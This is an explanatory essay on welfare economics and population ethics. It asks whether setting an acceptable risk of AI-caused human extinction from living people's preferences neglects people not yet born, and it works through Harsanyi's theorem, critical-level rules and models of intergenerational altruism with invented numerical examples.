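# Are future generations left out when living people's preferences set the acceptable risk of AI extinction?

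## Whose preferences are counted when a society accepts a risk of extinction

Advanced AI could make people much richer and healthier, but many AI researchers warn that it could also kill everyone. A society that goes ahead with it accepts a risk of extinction. Economists who ask how large a risk would be worth accepting usually start from the preferences of people alive today: how much they would pay to lower their chance of dying, and how much danger they would accept for a better life. People who have not been born yet have no preferences to include in that calculation, and extinction would prevent them from ever being born.

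The Stanford economist Charles Jones points to the difficulty in the last lines of a paper on this trade-off. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, writes that his model treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He adds that many people have the instinct that the two are not alike, and that following the instinct could lower the risk his model accepts. In his wording the 10% die "each period", but a one-off version with 8 billion people is easier to follow:

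| | Certain disaster: 10% of people die | Gamble: 10% chance that everyone dies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk to each person | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 800 million |
| People left alive | 7.2 billion | 8 billion, or nobody |
| Chance that nobody is ever born again | about 0 | 10% |

After the certain disaster, 7.2 billion people survive and go on to have children and grandchildren, while the gamble carries a one-in-ten chance of human extinction.

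### Adding up preferences

Preference aggregation uses a rule to turn many individuals' preferences into one ranking for society. The simplest rule is a sum. The standard argument for it, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, assumes a fixed set of people.

Suppose the rest of each person's life is worth *v* to them, being dead is worth zero, and who dies is random. In the certain disaster, each person has a 90% chance of keeping *v*, so the expected value is 0.9*v*. It is also 0.9*v* in the gamble. The totals for 8 billion people are therefore equal, so by this rule society should be indifferent between the two.

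The tie depends on the preferences being self-regarding, meaning they depend only on how one's own life goes. If anything, the calculation understates how bad the certain disaster is, because its survivors would have to live with the aftermath of 800 million deaths, and many would be bereaved. Everyone who survived the gamble would live in an undamaged world, so someone who cared only about their own life would probably mildly prefer the 10% chance of extinction.

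An all-in preference also includes concern for other people, including descendants, and this can break the tie in the other direction. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of GDP is worth spending each year for ten years to reduce a 1% extinction risk from AI. If people are entirely selfish, the answer is 15.8%. It rises to 29.5% if they also care about a future population the size of today's, with each new life valued at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Jones chose that weight for illustration and did not measure anyone's altruism, so the increase shows only how sensitive his model is to this assumption.

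All this matters because it feeds into the acceptable risk: the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead with AI still counts as better than not. Write *U*₀ for total welfare without AI and *U*ₐ for total welfare if AI goes well, and give extinction a value of zero. Going ahead at a risk *δ* is better as long as (1 − *δ*)*U*ₐ is larger than *U*₀, so the acceptable risk is

*δ*\* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*ₐ.

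Jones uses this formula and gets cutoffs from about 1% to above 90%, depending on what he assumes about the value of extra consumption, longer lives and the future.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the welfare of the living is 100 without AI and 125 with it if humanity survives. Counting only them, the acceptable risk is 20%. Suppose also that the welfare of people not yet born will be 900 if humanity survives, whether or not this generation goes ahead with AI (they might get the same technology later by a safer route). Counting everyone, the totals are 1,000 and 1,025, and the acceptable risk drops to about 2.4%. But if going ahead would also raise future people's welfare by a quarter, the totals are 1,000 and 1,250, and the acceptable risk is 20% again. Leaving people out changes the acceptable risk when their possible gain, in proportion to what they could lose, differs from that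 of the living.

### Why counting later people may not break the tie

Jones counts later generations, so the tie in his model does not come from ignoring them. His social planner, an imaginary decision-maker, adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born later, with a discount for time, and is still indifferent. Markus' Academy (2023), in its notes on a lecture Jones gave that May, describes the same result for a total utilitarian, someone who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare.

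This is because births in the model are a fixed percentage of the people alive, so if 10% of people die now, the population is 10% smaller at every later date. That removes 10% of all future welfare, which equals the expected loss from a 10% chance of losing all of it.

So the comparison depends partly on whether a population grows back. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a starker version with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He thought going from 99% to 100% was a larger loss than going from none to 99%, because it also removes every later generation. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that this reasoning assumes the survivors' descendants would eventually repopulate the world.

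Suppose that 100 billion people would be born in a future without any catastrophe (again an invented figure). The gamble then gives 90 billion births on average. The certain disaster also gives 90 billion if the population never recovers, but close to 100 billion if it recovers quickly. With a quick recovery, the gamble therefore leads to nearly 10 billion fewer births on average than the disaster, which is more than the number of people alive now.

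Alexandrie and Eden checked the assumption against three standard population models. It holds in the Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the number of people. It is unlikely to hold in a model where social norms fix the size of families, and it fails in the Barro-Becker model, where parents' choices about children depend on economic conditions. In their calibration of Barro-Becker, a shock can shrink the long-run population by a larger percentage than it killed, so the certain disaster could lead to a greater loss of future lives than the gamble. The models describe fertility under fairly ordinary conditions, so it's hard to know how far to trust them for a world that has just lost a tenth of its people, let alone 99%.

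The two cases still differ, even though their averages are equal. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The key difference seems to be that other people will outlive them. Someone can care about that without caring about the total number of future lives, and no sum of expected lives will reflect it.

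Parfit predicted that most people would not share his view of the last 1%. Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) examines whether laypeople do. Public spending is some evidence against the assumption that societies already treat extinction as specially bad. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's spending paper, Chevalier (2025) notes that his method has to assume that losing all human life costs the sum of the individual losses. She calculates that a value of roughly $0.75 million per life would justify American spending on asteroid defence, a tenth of the figure that Jones's method would suggest. People may regard extinction as less costly than the sum of the deaths, or they may have trouble judging very small probabilities. Chevalier can't distinguish between these explanations from this calculation.

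### People who will exist anyway, and people who may not

"People not yet born" means everyone who would be born after the decision about AI if humanity survives. There are three groups to keep separate: people alive now, people not yet born who will exist whatever society decides, and people not yet born whose existence depends on the decision.

- People alive now. They have preferences, and someone can ask them.
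- People who will be born whatever society chooses. They have no preferences yet, but they will, and today's choice can harm them.
- People whose birth depends on the choice. Under one option they live, and under the other they never do.

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit gives a clear example of harm to people who will be born either way. A technician is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands. Checking the tank would not have affected who had children with whom, so the same people would have been born and would have escaped the leak.

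Climate change and public debt look like larger versions of this. *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of the United Nations commission on environment and development, describes environmental damage as borrowing from future generations with no intention of repaying. Our children "will inherit the losses" and may damn us for it, so this debt is owed to people who will exist.

Parfit (1984) raises a complication in *The Non-Identity Problem*, arguing that which particular people exist depends on when their parents conceived them. A large climate or tax policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after enough generations nearly everyone alive will be a different person from those who would have existed without it. Most of the people who live under a bad climate policy in 2200 would therefore never have existed under a good one.

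For climate policy, this problem can be fixed fairly easily. Somebody will be alive in 2200 under either policy, so we can compare how the two sets of people fare. Parfit says most of us would accept the principle that, if further people are going to exist, it is better if they are the ones whose lives are more worth living, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. This principle doesn't cover extinction, which puts nobody in the place of the people it prevents and so leaves no worse-off inhabitants of 2200 to compare with the better-off ones. Extinction instead raises the question of whether it is better in itself for more people to exist, which Parfit allows in the same passage that we may doubt.

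The exceptions are children born between the decision and the catastrophe. If an AI system killed everyone ten years after its release, the children born in those ten years would be victims in the ordinary sense. But if humanity could otherwise have lasted for thousands of years, they are a tiny share of the people not yet born when society made its choice. For nearly all the others, whether they live at all depends on that choice.

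### Not counted, or not asked

In cost-benefit analysis, a person has standing if their gains and losses count in the calculation. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, describes the choice of whose preferences to count as often misunderstood or controversial. Analysts have mostly not made this choice for later generations. According to *The Social Discount Rate*, a paper by Long, Zerbe and Davis, they have traditionally not distinguished between benefits to current and future citizens. This is understandable for a bridge or a dam, since there will be people to use it.

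*The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (Whittington and MacRae, 1986) lists four ways a person can have standing. They can take part in the decision, or the analyst can count their preferences. If they cannot express preferences, the analyst can count their welfare, or other people can represent them without being chosen by them. Someone who does not exist cannot take part and has no preferences to count, so they can have standing only through their welfare or through representatives.

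A sum of living people's preferences can leave later people out by giving no weight to how their lives would go, or by giving them no say in the decision. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. Jones's planner gives weight to the welfare of later generations, but Jones sets the discount rate, and nobody represents those generations. A parliament could appoint a guardian for future generations but instruct the guardian to protect only people who are going to exist, which would do nothing for anyone whose birth depends on the decision.

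Future generations also have less recourse when the risk is extinction. Voters who inherit a public debt can repudiate it, raise taxes, or at least condemn the people who ran it up. When a society accepts a risk of extinction, later people can judge that decision only if humanity survives, and they may well approve of it. Their approval would be poor evidence that the decision was fair, because if humanity had gone extinct, no one would have been left to object.

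### The question and the evidence

Calling this an "omission" assumes that people who never exist are owed something, which is disputed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, though versions of the view differ on which people count. On an impersonal view, additional good lives make an outcome better, whoever lives them. Whether people who never exist should count is a moral question, and how much living people already count them through concern for their descendants is a practical one. Both affect how the risk living people would accept compares with the risk that would be acceptable if every possible future life were counted.

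No single kind of evidence can answer this question. Theorems show what a society commits itself to by adding up preferences when the set of people isn't fixed, but people can reject the premises. Whether never existing is a loss is a matter for moral argument. Calibrated models turn assumptions about welfare, growth and discounting into an acceptable risk, and the invented example above suggests that the result depends heavily on those assumptions. Cost-benefit analysis can test whether leaving out future generations matters in practice. If purely selfish people would already want far more spent on safety than governments spend, the direction of policy is clear without settling what anyone owes to the unborn. Direct evidence of what living people want for later generations has to come from surveys and experiments.

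## Harsanyi's theorem when some people may never exist

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi showed that anyone who accepts three fairly modest assumptions has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. He took a fixed list of people and assumed that:

- each person on the list obeys expected utility theory, meaning that every outcome has a number (a utility) for that person, who ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers
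- society ranks gambles in the same way, with its own number for each outcome
- whenever everyone on the list is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too, which economists call Pareto indifference.

It follows that society's number for an outcome *x* is

*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*),

where *u*₁ is the first person's utility, *a*₁ is the weight on it, and so on down the list. (There can also be a constant, which never affects the ranking.) None of the three assumptions mentions adding anything up, so it's worth seeing where the sum comes from.

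### The reasoning for two people

Suppose the list contains only Ann and Ben. Let (4, 0) stand for an outcome worth 4 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and set society's scale so that *W*(0, 0) = 0. Society's number for an outcome can depend only on the pair of utilities, because Ann and Ben are both indifferent between any two outcomes with the same pair.

Now toss a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails | Ann expects | Ben expects |
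| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First gamble | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Second gamble | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 2 | 2 |

Ann and Ben are both indifferent between these gambles, so society must be too. For society, the first gamble is worth half of *W*(4, 4), and the second is worth half of *W*(4, 0) plus half of *W*(0, 4). Therefore *W*(4, 4) = *W*(4, 0) + *W*(0, 4), and the same argument works for any other pair of utilities. This means *W* is the sum of a part that depends only on Ann's utility and a part that depends only on Ben's.

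Ann's part also has to be proportional to her utility. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 0) is worth as much to her as (2, 0) for certain, and Ben gets zero in every case, so *W*(2, 0) is half of *W*(4, 0). Repeating this with other probabilities gives *a*₁*u*₁. The argument requires outcomes like (4, 0) and (0, 4) to be available for comparison, and *Measure of Morality* (2025) includes this as an explicit condition when it restates the theorem.

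Someone who cares about equality could reject the coin-toss step, since the second gamble always leaves one person better off than the other. Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, use almost the same case to show where egalitarian rules differ from additive ones. But this objection doesn't help anyone who thinks extinction is specially bad, because in Jones's comparison the gamble on extinction is the option in which everybody shares the same fate.

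The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that a later version cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility is meaningful. These utilities come from how people rank gambles, so calling their sum "total welfare" assumes that the same numbers measure how well people's lives go. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem*, prove that no rule can satisfy their full set of conditions if it must also handle people whose gamble-based utilities differ from their welfare.

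### Who is on the list

The argument does not explain why the list contains only Ann and Ben. If a third person, Cara, prefers the first gamble to the second, then adding her means that not everyone is indifferent, and society may then prefer the first gamble too. The theorem works equally well for a list of taxpayers or a list of men, and in each case it gives a sum over the people on that list. Whoever applies it must first decide who "everyone" is.

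People who will be born whatever society decides could be added to the list without technical difficulty, since they have a level of welfare in every outcome. Living people whom an AI catastrophe would kill also pose no difficulty, because their shortened lives still have a value. The difficulty arises with people who exist in some outcomes but not in others.

### A policy that ends all births

Suppose the list includes all 8 billion living people and nobody else, and society can choose between two policies. Under Continue, people go on having children. Under Last Generation, nobody is ever born again, and machines look after the remaining people so well that each person's life goes exactly as it would have under Continue. Say the rest of each person's life is worth 50 to that person.

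If everyone's preferences are self-regarding, every living person is indifferent between the policies, so society must be indifferent too. The total is 400 billion under either policy, and the two totals stay equal whatever weights people are given. The calculation doesn't include the number of people who would have been born under Continue, so the result is the same whether that number is a thousand or a quadrillion.

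A small benefit to the living also breaks the tie. Suppose the machines are slightly better than human carers, so that Last Generation is worth 50.01 to each living person. If society must prefer whatever everyone on the list prefers, a natural companion to Pareto indifference, it now has to end all births for a gain of 0.01 each. Extinction normally involves killing people, and a sum of self-regarding preferences counts those deaths. In this example nobody is killed and the births simply stop. For a technology with that one effect, the acceptable risk is 100%.

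Blackorby and colleagues report that the economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen wanted to drop the expected utility assumption at the level of society, because it leaves no room for fairness in how an outcome comes about. Dropping it would not remove the tie between Continue and Last Generation, which follows directly from Pareto indifference. To avoid the tie, society would have to drop Pareto indifference, change the list, or count different preferences.

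The last of these is the smallest change. Suppose a third of living people have all-in preferences and care enough about humanity's survival that Continue is worth 3 units more to them. The rest don't care either way. Averaged over all 8 billion people, that comes to 1 unit each:

| | Own lives | Concern for humanity's survival | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 400 billion | 8 billion | 408 billion |
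| Last Generation | 400 billion | 0 | 400 billion |

Society now prefers Continue, and will keep preferring it until Last Generation offers living people more than 1 extra unit each on average.

Even so, the result depends on how much living people care about future people. If the number of future births rises from 100 billion to 100 trillion, the total stays at 408 billion unless living people care about the number. Anyone who thinks humanity ought to die out would count on the other side. If concern for descendants faded over the next few decades, Last Generation would become acceptable again, although the lives it prevented would be just as good as before. So the size of the 8 billion term matters a great deal, and it depends on both how altruistic people are and how one models altruism.

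### Possible people have a gap in their utilities

The other option is to put everyone who might ever live on the list. Suppose Cara will be born only under Continue, and that her life would be worth 60. If society tosses a coin between the two policies, the gamble's value to her is half of 60 plus half the value to her of never existing. Without a number for the value of never existing, we cannot say whether Cara is indifferent between two gambles, so the theorem cannot be applied.

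Suppose someone simply supplies a number, *ν*, the same for everyone. There are *M* names on the list, and *N* of them live in a particular outcome. With equal weights, the total for that outcome is the welfare of those who live plus (*M* − *N*)*ν* for those who don't. That is the same as

the sum of (*u*ᵢ − *ν*) over those who live, plus *Mν*.

The last term is the same in every outcome, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Society therefore ranks outcomes by adding up the amount by which each living person's welfare exceeds *ν*. This makes the value of never existing a critical level, the lifetime welfare above which adding a person makes an outcome better.

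We cannot get this number from Cara's own preferences. She has none if she is never born, and if she is born she can say that she is glad to be alive, but only people who exist can answer. The philosopher John Broome thinks that comparing living with never living makes no sense. If living were better for Cara, then never living would have been worse for her, but if she had never lived, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for.

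Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, disagree. They argue that we can talk sensibly about the children Admiral Nelson would have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar, and that we can say a son with a great life ahead of him would have been better off being born. They need only some level of welfare that counts as equivalent to never existing, and they don't assign any welfare to people who never exist. But even if they are right, an observer makes this judgement on the child's behalf, which doesn't give the child a preference.

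Another idea is to ask existing people how much they value having been born, and to apply their answers to possible people. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve see problems with this too. A man whose life is mostly suffering may still regard his existence as very valuable, because he has acted well or because he believes God intended it. A repentant villain with a comfortable life may think the opposite. If society took such answers at face value, creating members of a sect who believe they are fulfilling God's plan would count for more than creating equally well-off people without that belief.

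Blackorby and colleagues set the zero of lifetime welfare at a life that is as good, for the person living it, as a life without any experiences. A living person can at least consider this comparison, since it is between two lives. But it doesn't settle the critical level, because one can believe that a life at 5 is worth living for the person who has it and deny that adding such a life makes the world better.

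### Filling the gap with a critical level

Blackorby and colleagues leave a person's utility undefined wherever that person doesn't exist. They apply an assumption like Harsanyi's only to gambles in which the same people exist in every outcome, and they add an anonymity condition, under which it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. For all other gambles they need one more assumption, the critical-level population principle. Under this principle, there is a fixed level *c*, zero or higher, such that adding a person with lifetime welfare *c* to a state where that person would not have existed never changes the ranking.

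In their example, one person has welfare 10 in the first state of the world and 20 in the second. Another has 12 in the first state and doesn't exist in the second. Putting *c* in the empty cell gives an equally good gamble in which both people live in both states, and Harsanyi's reasoning then applies. Their conclusion is that society must rank gambles by the expected value of

*V* = sum of (*w*ᵢ − *c*) over everyone who ever lives,

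where *w*ᵢ is person *i*'s lifetime welfare. Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, had already derived rules of this family without risk.

Because a single fixed critical level is a strong assumption, the 2003 paper also considers a weaker version in which the level can depend on how many people are alive and how well off they are. It turns out that the level can vary with the size of the population but not with welfare. When the same people exist either way, society is indifferent between a gamble and giving each person the average of its possible outcomes for certain. The critical level at the average must then equal the average of the critical levels, which makes it a straight-line function of average welfare. It also may not fall below zero, however high or low welfare goes, so the line must be flat.

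Blackorby and colleagues illustrate their formula with an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth unless an expensive programme diverts it. If nobody acts, 10 billion people will have lived, with an average welfare of 50. The programme has a 50% chance of working. If it works, 20 billion people live at an average of 40, and if it fails, 10 billion live at an average of 35. With a critical level of 0, trying the programme scores 575 (in billions) and doing nothing scores 500. With a critical level of 20, trying scores 275 and doing nothing scores 300, so under the formula society should let the asteroid hit. Trying scores higher only when the critical level is below 15.

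A similar calculation gives an acceptable risk from AI. These numbers are invented:

- Without AI, 8 billion living people and 100 billion people not yet born all have a lifetime welfare of 60.
- If AI goes well, living people have 70. Later people still have 60, because they would have got the technology anyway.
- If AI causes extinction, living people have 40 and nobody else is born.

In billions, a good outcome adds 8 × 10 = 80 compared with not going ahead. Extinction is worse than the good outcome by 8 × 30 = 240 for the living, plus 100 × (60 − *c*) for the people who are never born. The acceptable risk is the first number divided by the total loss:

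*δ*\* = 80 / (240 + 100(60 − *c*)).

| Critical level | Value placed on later lives (billions) | Acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6,000 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 60 | 0 | 33% |

If only living people are on the list, each gains 10 or loses 30 relative to the good outcome, and the acceptable risk is 10/30, also 33%. So if a society's critical level equals the welfare that later people would have had, it can put every possible person on its list and still accept exactly the risk that self-regarding living people would accept. At a critical level of 62, it should go ahead even if extinction is certain, because it now counts each of those 100 billion lives, at a welfare of 60, as making the world slightly worse.

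Both ends of the range have uncomfortable implications. With a critical level of zero, a trillion people with lives worth 1 each are better than 10 billion with lives worth 60, an example of the repugnant conclusion. With a critical level of 50, adding 5 people with miserable lives at −10 (a change of −300) is better than adding 100 people with decent lives at 45 (a change of −500), an example of the sadistic conclusion. Bykvist (2007) thinks that the repugnant conclusion is the lesser evil and would set the critical level at the point where a life is neutral for the person living it. A society that agreed with him would be near the top row of the table.

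### Why one level, and not a range

Many people would say that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (2005) traces our moral instincts about population to this thought. On this view, adding a happy person matters only through their effects on others.

Broome's book *Weighing Lives* shows how hard it is to keep this intuition. Unlike Harsanyi, he starts from how good outcomes are, not from anyone's preferences about existing. The chapter *The Neutral Level for Existence* (2004) derives a single level of welfare at which adding a person is neither better nor worse. Suppose adding Cara at welfare level 60 is exactly as good as not adding her, and so is adding her at 70. Then a world with Cara at 60 is exactly as good as one with her at 70. But the second world is better for her and the same for everyone else, so at most one level can be neutral in this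 sense.

One way out is to say that some populations can't be ranked against each other. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *Population ethics with thresholds*, note that most work in the field assumes every pair can be. Suppose a society treats every critical level from 0 to 50 as reasonable and reaches a verdict only when all of them give the same one. In the AI example, it would accept a risk below 1.3%, reject one above 6.5%, and have no answer in between. That seems to describe many people's uncertainty fairly, but it is awkward for a government that has to decide.

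### Never existing as one more outcome

*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2016) fills the gap differently. It adds never existing, written Ω, to the possible outcomes for an individual. It then takes a single ranking of individual prospects, which covers all comparisons within and between people, and derives society's ranking from it using three assumptions. First, society's ranking depends only on the prospect each person faces. Second, swapping people's identities makes no difference to that ranking, even when the swap happens inside a larger gamble. Third, society's ranking matches the individual ranking when it compares cases in which everyone in a group faces the same prospect and is sure to share the same fate.

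Society then compares two policies by averaging the prospects of everyone on the list under each one. Suppose that under one policy Ann lives at 60 for certain and Ben has a 50% chance of living at 60. The average prospect is a 75% chance of a life at 60 and a 25% chance of Ω. Under the other policy Ann lives at 80 and Ben never exists, so the average prospect is a 50% chance of a life at 80 and a 50% chance of Ω. Society prefers the policy whose average prospect is better for one individual.

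If Ω has a value of *ν* and the individual ranking follows expected utility, the first policy is worth 45 + 0.25*ν* and the second 40 + 0.5*ν*. The first is better if *ν* is below 20. The critical-level formula gives the same answer, with *c* in place of *ν*.

When the population can vary, the method needs one further condition, called Omega Independence. Mixing the same chance of never existing (Ω) into two prospects must not change which is better. Suppose an analyst adds a billion people to the list who won't exist under either policy. Every average prospect then contains a larger share of Ω, which could reverse the ranking without this condition. With the condition, all lists that include everyone who might live under either policy give the same ranking. Leaving out people who might live can still change it.

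McCarthy and colleagues don't assume expected utility for individuals or for society. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, don't assume it for society either. They derive both it and total utilitarianism for populations of different sizes from weaker dominance conditions. So arguing against expected utility isn't enough to justify leaving possible people off the list.

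### Risk to the size of the population

Spears and Zuber do keep expected utility for society and look for more basic reasons to accept the critical-level rule. Their version first applies an increasing function *g* to each person's welfare, so society ranks gambles by the expected sum of *g*(*w*ᵢ) − *g*(*c*). If *g* flattens out as welfare rises, the rule gives priority to the worse off. Spears and Zuber assume some standard conditions, including anonymity and that adding a person is neutral in at least one case, and then show three ways to reach the rule.

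The first adds a principle about people who might exist. Suppose one possible person would have a life at welfare level 2 and another a life at level 1, and the sum of their chances of existing is fixed. Under the principle, it is better to give the higher chance to the person who would have the better life. An egalitarian rule can violate this principle when the better-off person might live alongside somebody who has less. The route closest to Harsanyi's requires society to prefer a gamble if it gives each person a better prospect, where "better" means what society would prefer if that person were the only one. It also assumes that the critical level is constant when there is no risk.

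The remaining route matters most for extinction. It requires that people who are certain to exist at a fixed level of welfare not affect how society ranks prospects for everyone else, and that society be neutral about risk to the size of the population. Under the second condition, 10 billion lives at some level of welfare are exactly as good as a 50% chance of 5 billion and a 50% chance of 15 billion at the same level. Spears and Zuber say in a footnote that extinction counts as a smaller population like any other, because many people have already lived.

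This brings back the tie between certain disaster and a gamble on extinction. Suppose one policy is sure to prevent 10% of all future births, and another has a 10% chance of preventing all of them. If everyone's welfare is the same, the critical-level rule ranks the two equally, whatever the critical level. Counting possible people makes extinction much worse than it looks when only living people count, but only in proportion to the number of lives lost. Spears and Zuber accept that some readers will see this as a drawback of the rule. They also mention earlier work by Bommier and Zuber on a "preference for catastrophe avoidance", which departs from risk neutrality.

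If anonymity covers everyone who ever lives, society also can't give people less weight because they are born later. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1995) find in *Intertemporal population ethics* that a related set of conditions rules out social discounting. Jones's planner does discount, so it is not applying any of these extended theorems. Someone who wants to include everyone who ever lives and still use a discount rate needs a separate argument for that rate, such as the chance that humanity dies out from a cause other than AI.

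### Is this still preference aggregation?

One can object that the theorem no longer aggregates preferences once it covers possible people. Harsanyi began with people who had preferences and asked what society owed them. In the extended versions, most of the people covered may never have preferences, and the evaluator sets the critical level.

McCarthy and colleagues reply that the individual ranking in their theorem doesn't have to be anyone's preference. It can be the ranking that society would have if only one person were ever going to live. Whether a life at 60 is better than Ω then depends on whether society should prefer a world with one person at 60 to an empty one. Answering that doesn't require asking Cara or deciding whether never existing would be bad for her.

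In its defence, the extended theorem reduces to Harsanyi's sum when the same people live under every option, because the critical level cancels out. Harsanyi's own theorem also depended on judgements that nobody's preferences supplied, since someone had to draw up the list and decide how to compare one person's utility with another's.

The reply works as a defence of the rule, but it means that the rule adds up welfare rather than preferences, and that it relies on a moral judgement about when a life improves the world. In the AI example, that judgement moves the acceptable risk from 1.3% to 33%, and a government could not work out which figure to use by studying self-regarding preferences. Living people also have opinions about whether the world is better with more good lives in it, and a government could ask them and use their answers to set its critical level. The people whose births are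 at stake would then be counted, but living people would decide how much weight they get.

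## How much weight descendants get through the altruism of the living

One reply to the worry that people not yet born are left out is that most living people want their children and grandchildren to live well, so a sum of all-in preferences already includes later generations. The strength of this reply depends on how much weight those generations get and on what living people want for them.

The standard model of such concern goes back to the economist Robert Barro, who used it in 1974 to study government debt. Groth (2016), in *Bequests and the modified golden rule*, sets it out in a chapter of lecture notes. Each generation cares about its own lives and about its children's welfare, which in turn includes the children's concern for their own children. Write *u*ₜ for how well generation *t*'s own lives go, *A*ₜ for its all-in welfare, and *β* for the weight parents put on the next generation's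 all-in welfare. For the living generation,

*A*₀ = *u*₀ + *βA*₁.

The same equation holds for every later generation, so substituting again and again gives

*A*₀ = *u*₀ + *βu*₁ + *β*²*u*₂ + *β*³*u*₃ + …

Generation *t* therefore gets weight *β*ᵗ. Nobody in the model cares directly about anyone beyond their own children, but each generation acts as if it cared about all its descendants, and less about the later ones.

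With *β* = 0.8, children count 0.8 times as much as the living generation, grandchildren 0.64 and the tenth generation about 0.11. If every generation's lives are equally good, all the later ones together count 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 times as much as the living one. The first ten generations, born over roughly the next three centuries, make up about 3.6 of that 4. Everyone born after that together counts about 0.4 times as much as the living generation, however long humanity lasts.

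In Groth's notes, *β* is the weight per child multiplied by the number of children per parent, so it already reflects population growth. A *β* of 0.8 corresponds to an effective discount rate of about 0.7% a year if generations are 30 years apart. If parents gave each child a weight of 0.8 and had 1.25 children each, *β* would be 1 and the total weight of all future generations would be infinite if there were no last generation. Groth assumes that *β* stays below 1. With the same weight per child but 0.8 children per parent, or about 1.6 per woman, *β* is 0.64, and later generations together count only 1.8 times as much as the living.

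### What this does to the acceptable risk

Take the earlier invented example, in which the living have a welfare of 100 without AI and 125 if AI goes well. Suppose each later generation would have 100 either way, and count extinction as zero for everyone. The acceptable risk is then

*δ*\* = 25 / (125 + 100*β*/(1 − *β*)).

| *β* | Weight of all later generations together | Acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
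| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.25% |

Altruism with *β* = 0.8 cuts the acceptable risk by about three-quarters, but it approaches zero only as *β* approaches 1. Counting 10,000 later generations equally with the living would give an acceptable risk of 0.0025%, almost 2,000 times lower than the figure for *β* = 0.8.

A grandmother may also care about her granddaughter directly, not only through her son. *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017) models this. Suppose the living put weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, halving each generation, on the all-in welfare of their descendants. Grandchildren's own lives then count 0.2 directly and 0.4 × 0.4 through their parents, for a total of 0.36. From the children onwards, each generation's own lives get 90% of the weight of the one before. These weights still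 add up to 4, so the acceptable risk is still 4.8%, but the tenth generation now counts 0.16 instead of 0.11.

In this model, each generation also favours itself more than its ancestors would want. In Galperti and Strulovici's example, a grandmother thinks her son should pass on more to his daughter than he wants to, although she would do the same in his place. Similarly, if the children's generation made the choice about AI, they would accept a 4.8% risk of extinction. Their parents, who give the children a weight of 0.4 and everyone after them 3.6, would want them to accept only 2.4%.

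### Concern for whom, and for what

All these figures combine several attitudes into a single number. One is concern for children who are already born. Any sum that covers everyone alive already includes those children's deaths, so for a parent who will have no more children, 0.8 of the 4 units goes to people the sum already covers. Even an analysis limited to existing people, such as Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), can count a mother's fear for her five-year-old. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) makes the related point that discounting future welfare also disadvantages young people who are alive today, because generations overlap.

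People may also care how well later children's lives go if any are born. Someone may save for possible grandchildren, or vote for clean rivers on their behalf, and not mind if none are ever born. This concern matters a great deal for debt and pollution, but extinction doesn't frustrate it, because there would be no later children to be badly off.

A person may also want later people to exist. Of these attitudes, only this one makes extinction a loss beyond the deaths of the living. Someone who cared a great deal about how well any later children live, but lacked this wish, would be indifferent between Continue and Last Generation, the policy described earlier that ends all births and leaves every living person's life as it was.

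The *β* model can separate these attitudes with one more number. Let *k* be the welfare at which living people don't mind whether a later generation exists. Generation *t* then adds *β*ᵗ(*u*ₜ − *k*) if it exists and nothing if it doesn't. This works like a critical level, except that *k* describes what living people want and not what makes the world better. With *β* = 0.8, the acceptable risk is:

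| *k* | AI doesn't affect later people's welfare | AI raises it from 100 to 125 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.8% | 20% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 29% |
| 100 | 20% | 56% |

At *k* = 100, living people don't mind whether a generation with today's welfare ever exists. In the middle column they accept the same 20% risk as people who care only about themselves, and in the right-hand column they accept far more. They accept more because they want the benefits of AI for their grandchildren but don't mind if there are no grandchildren. Few parents probably feel exactly like this, but the example shows that caring more about descendants doesn't always make people more cautious about extinction.

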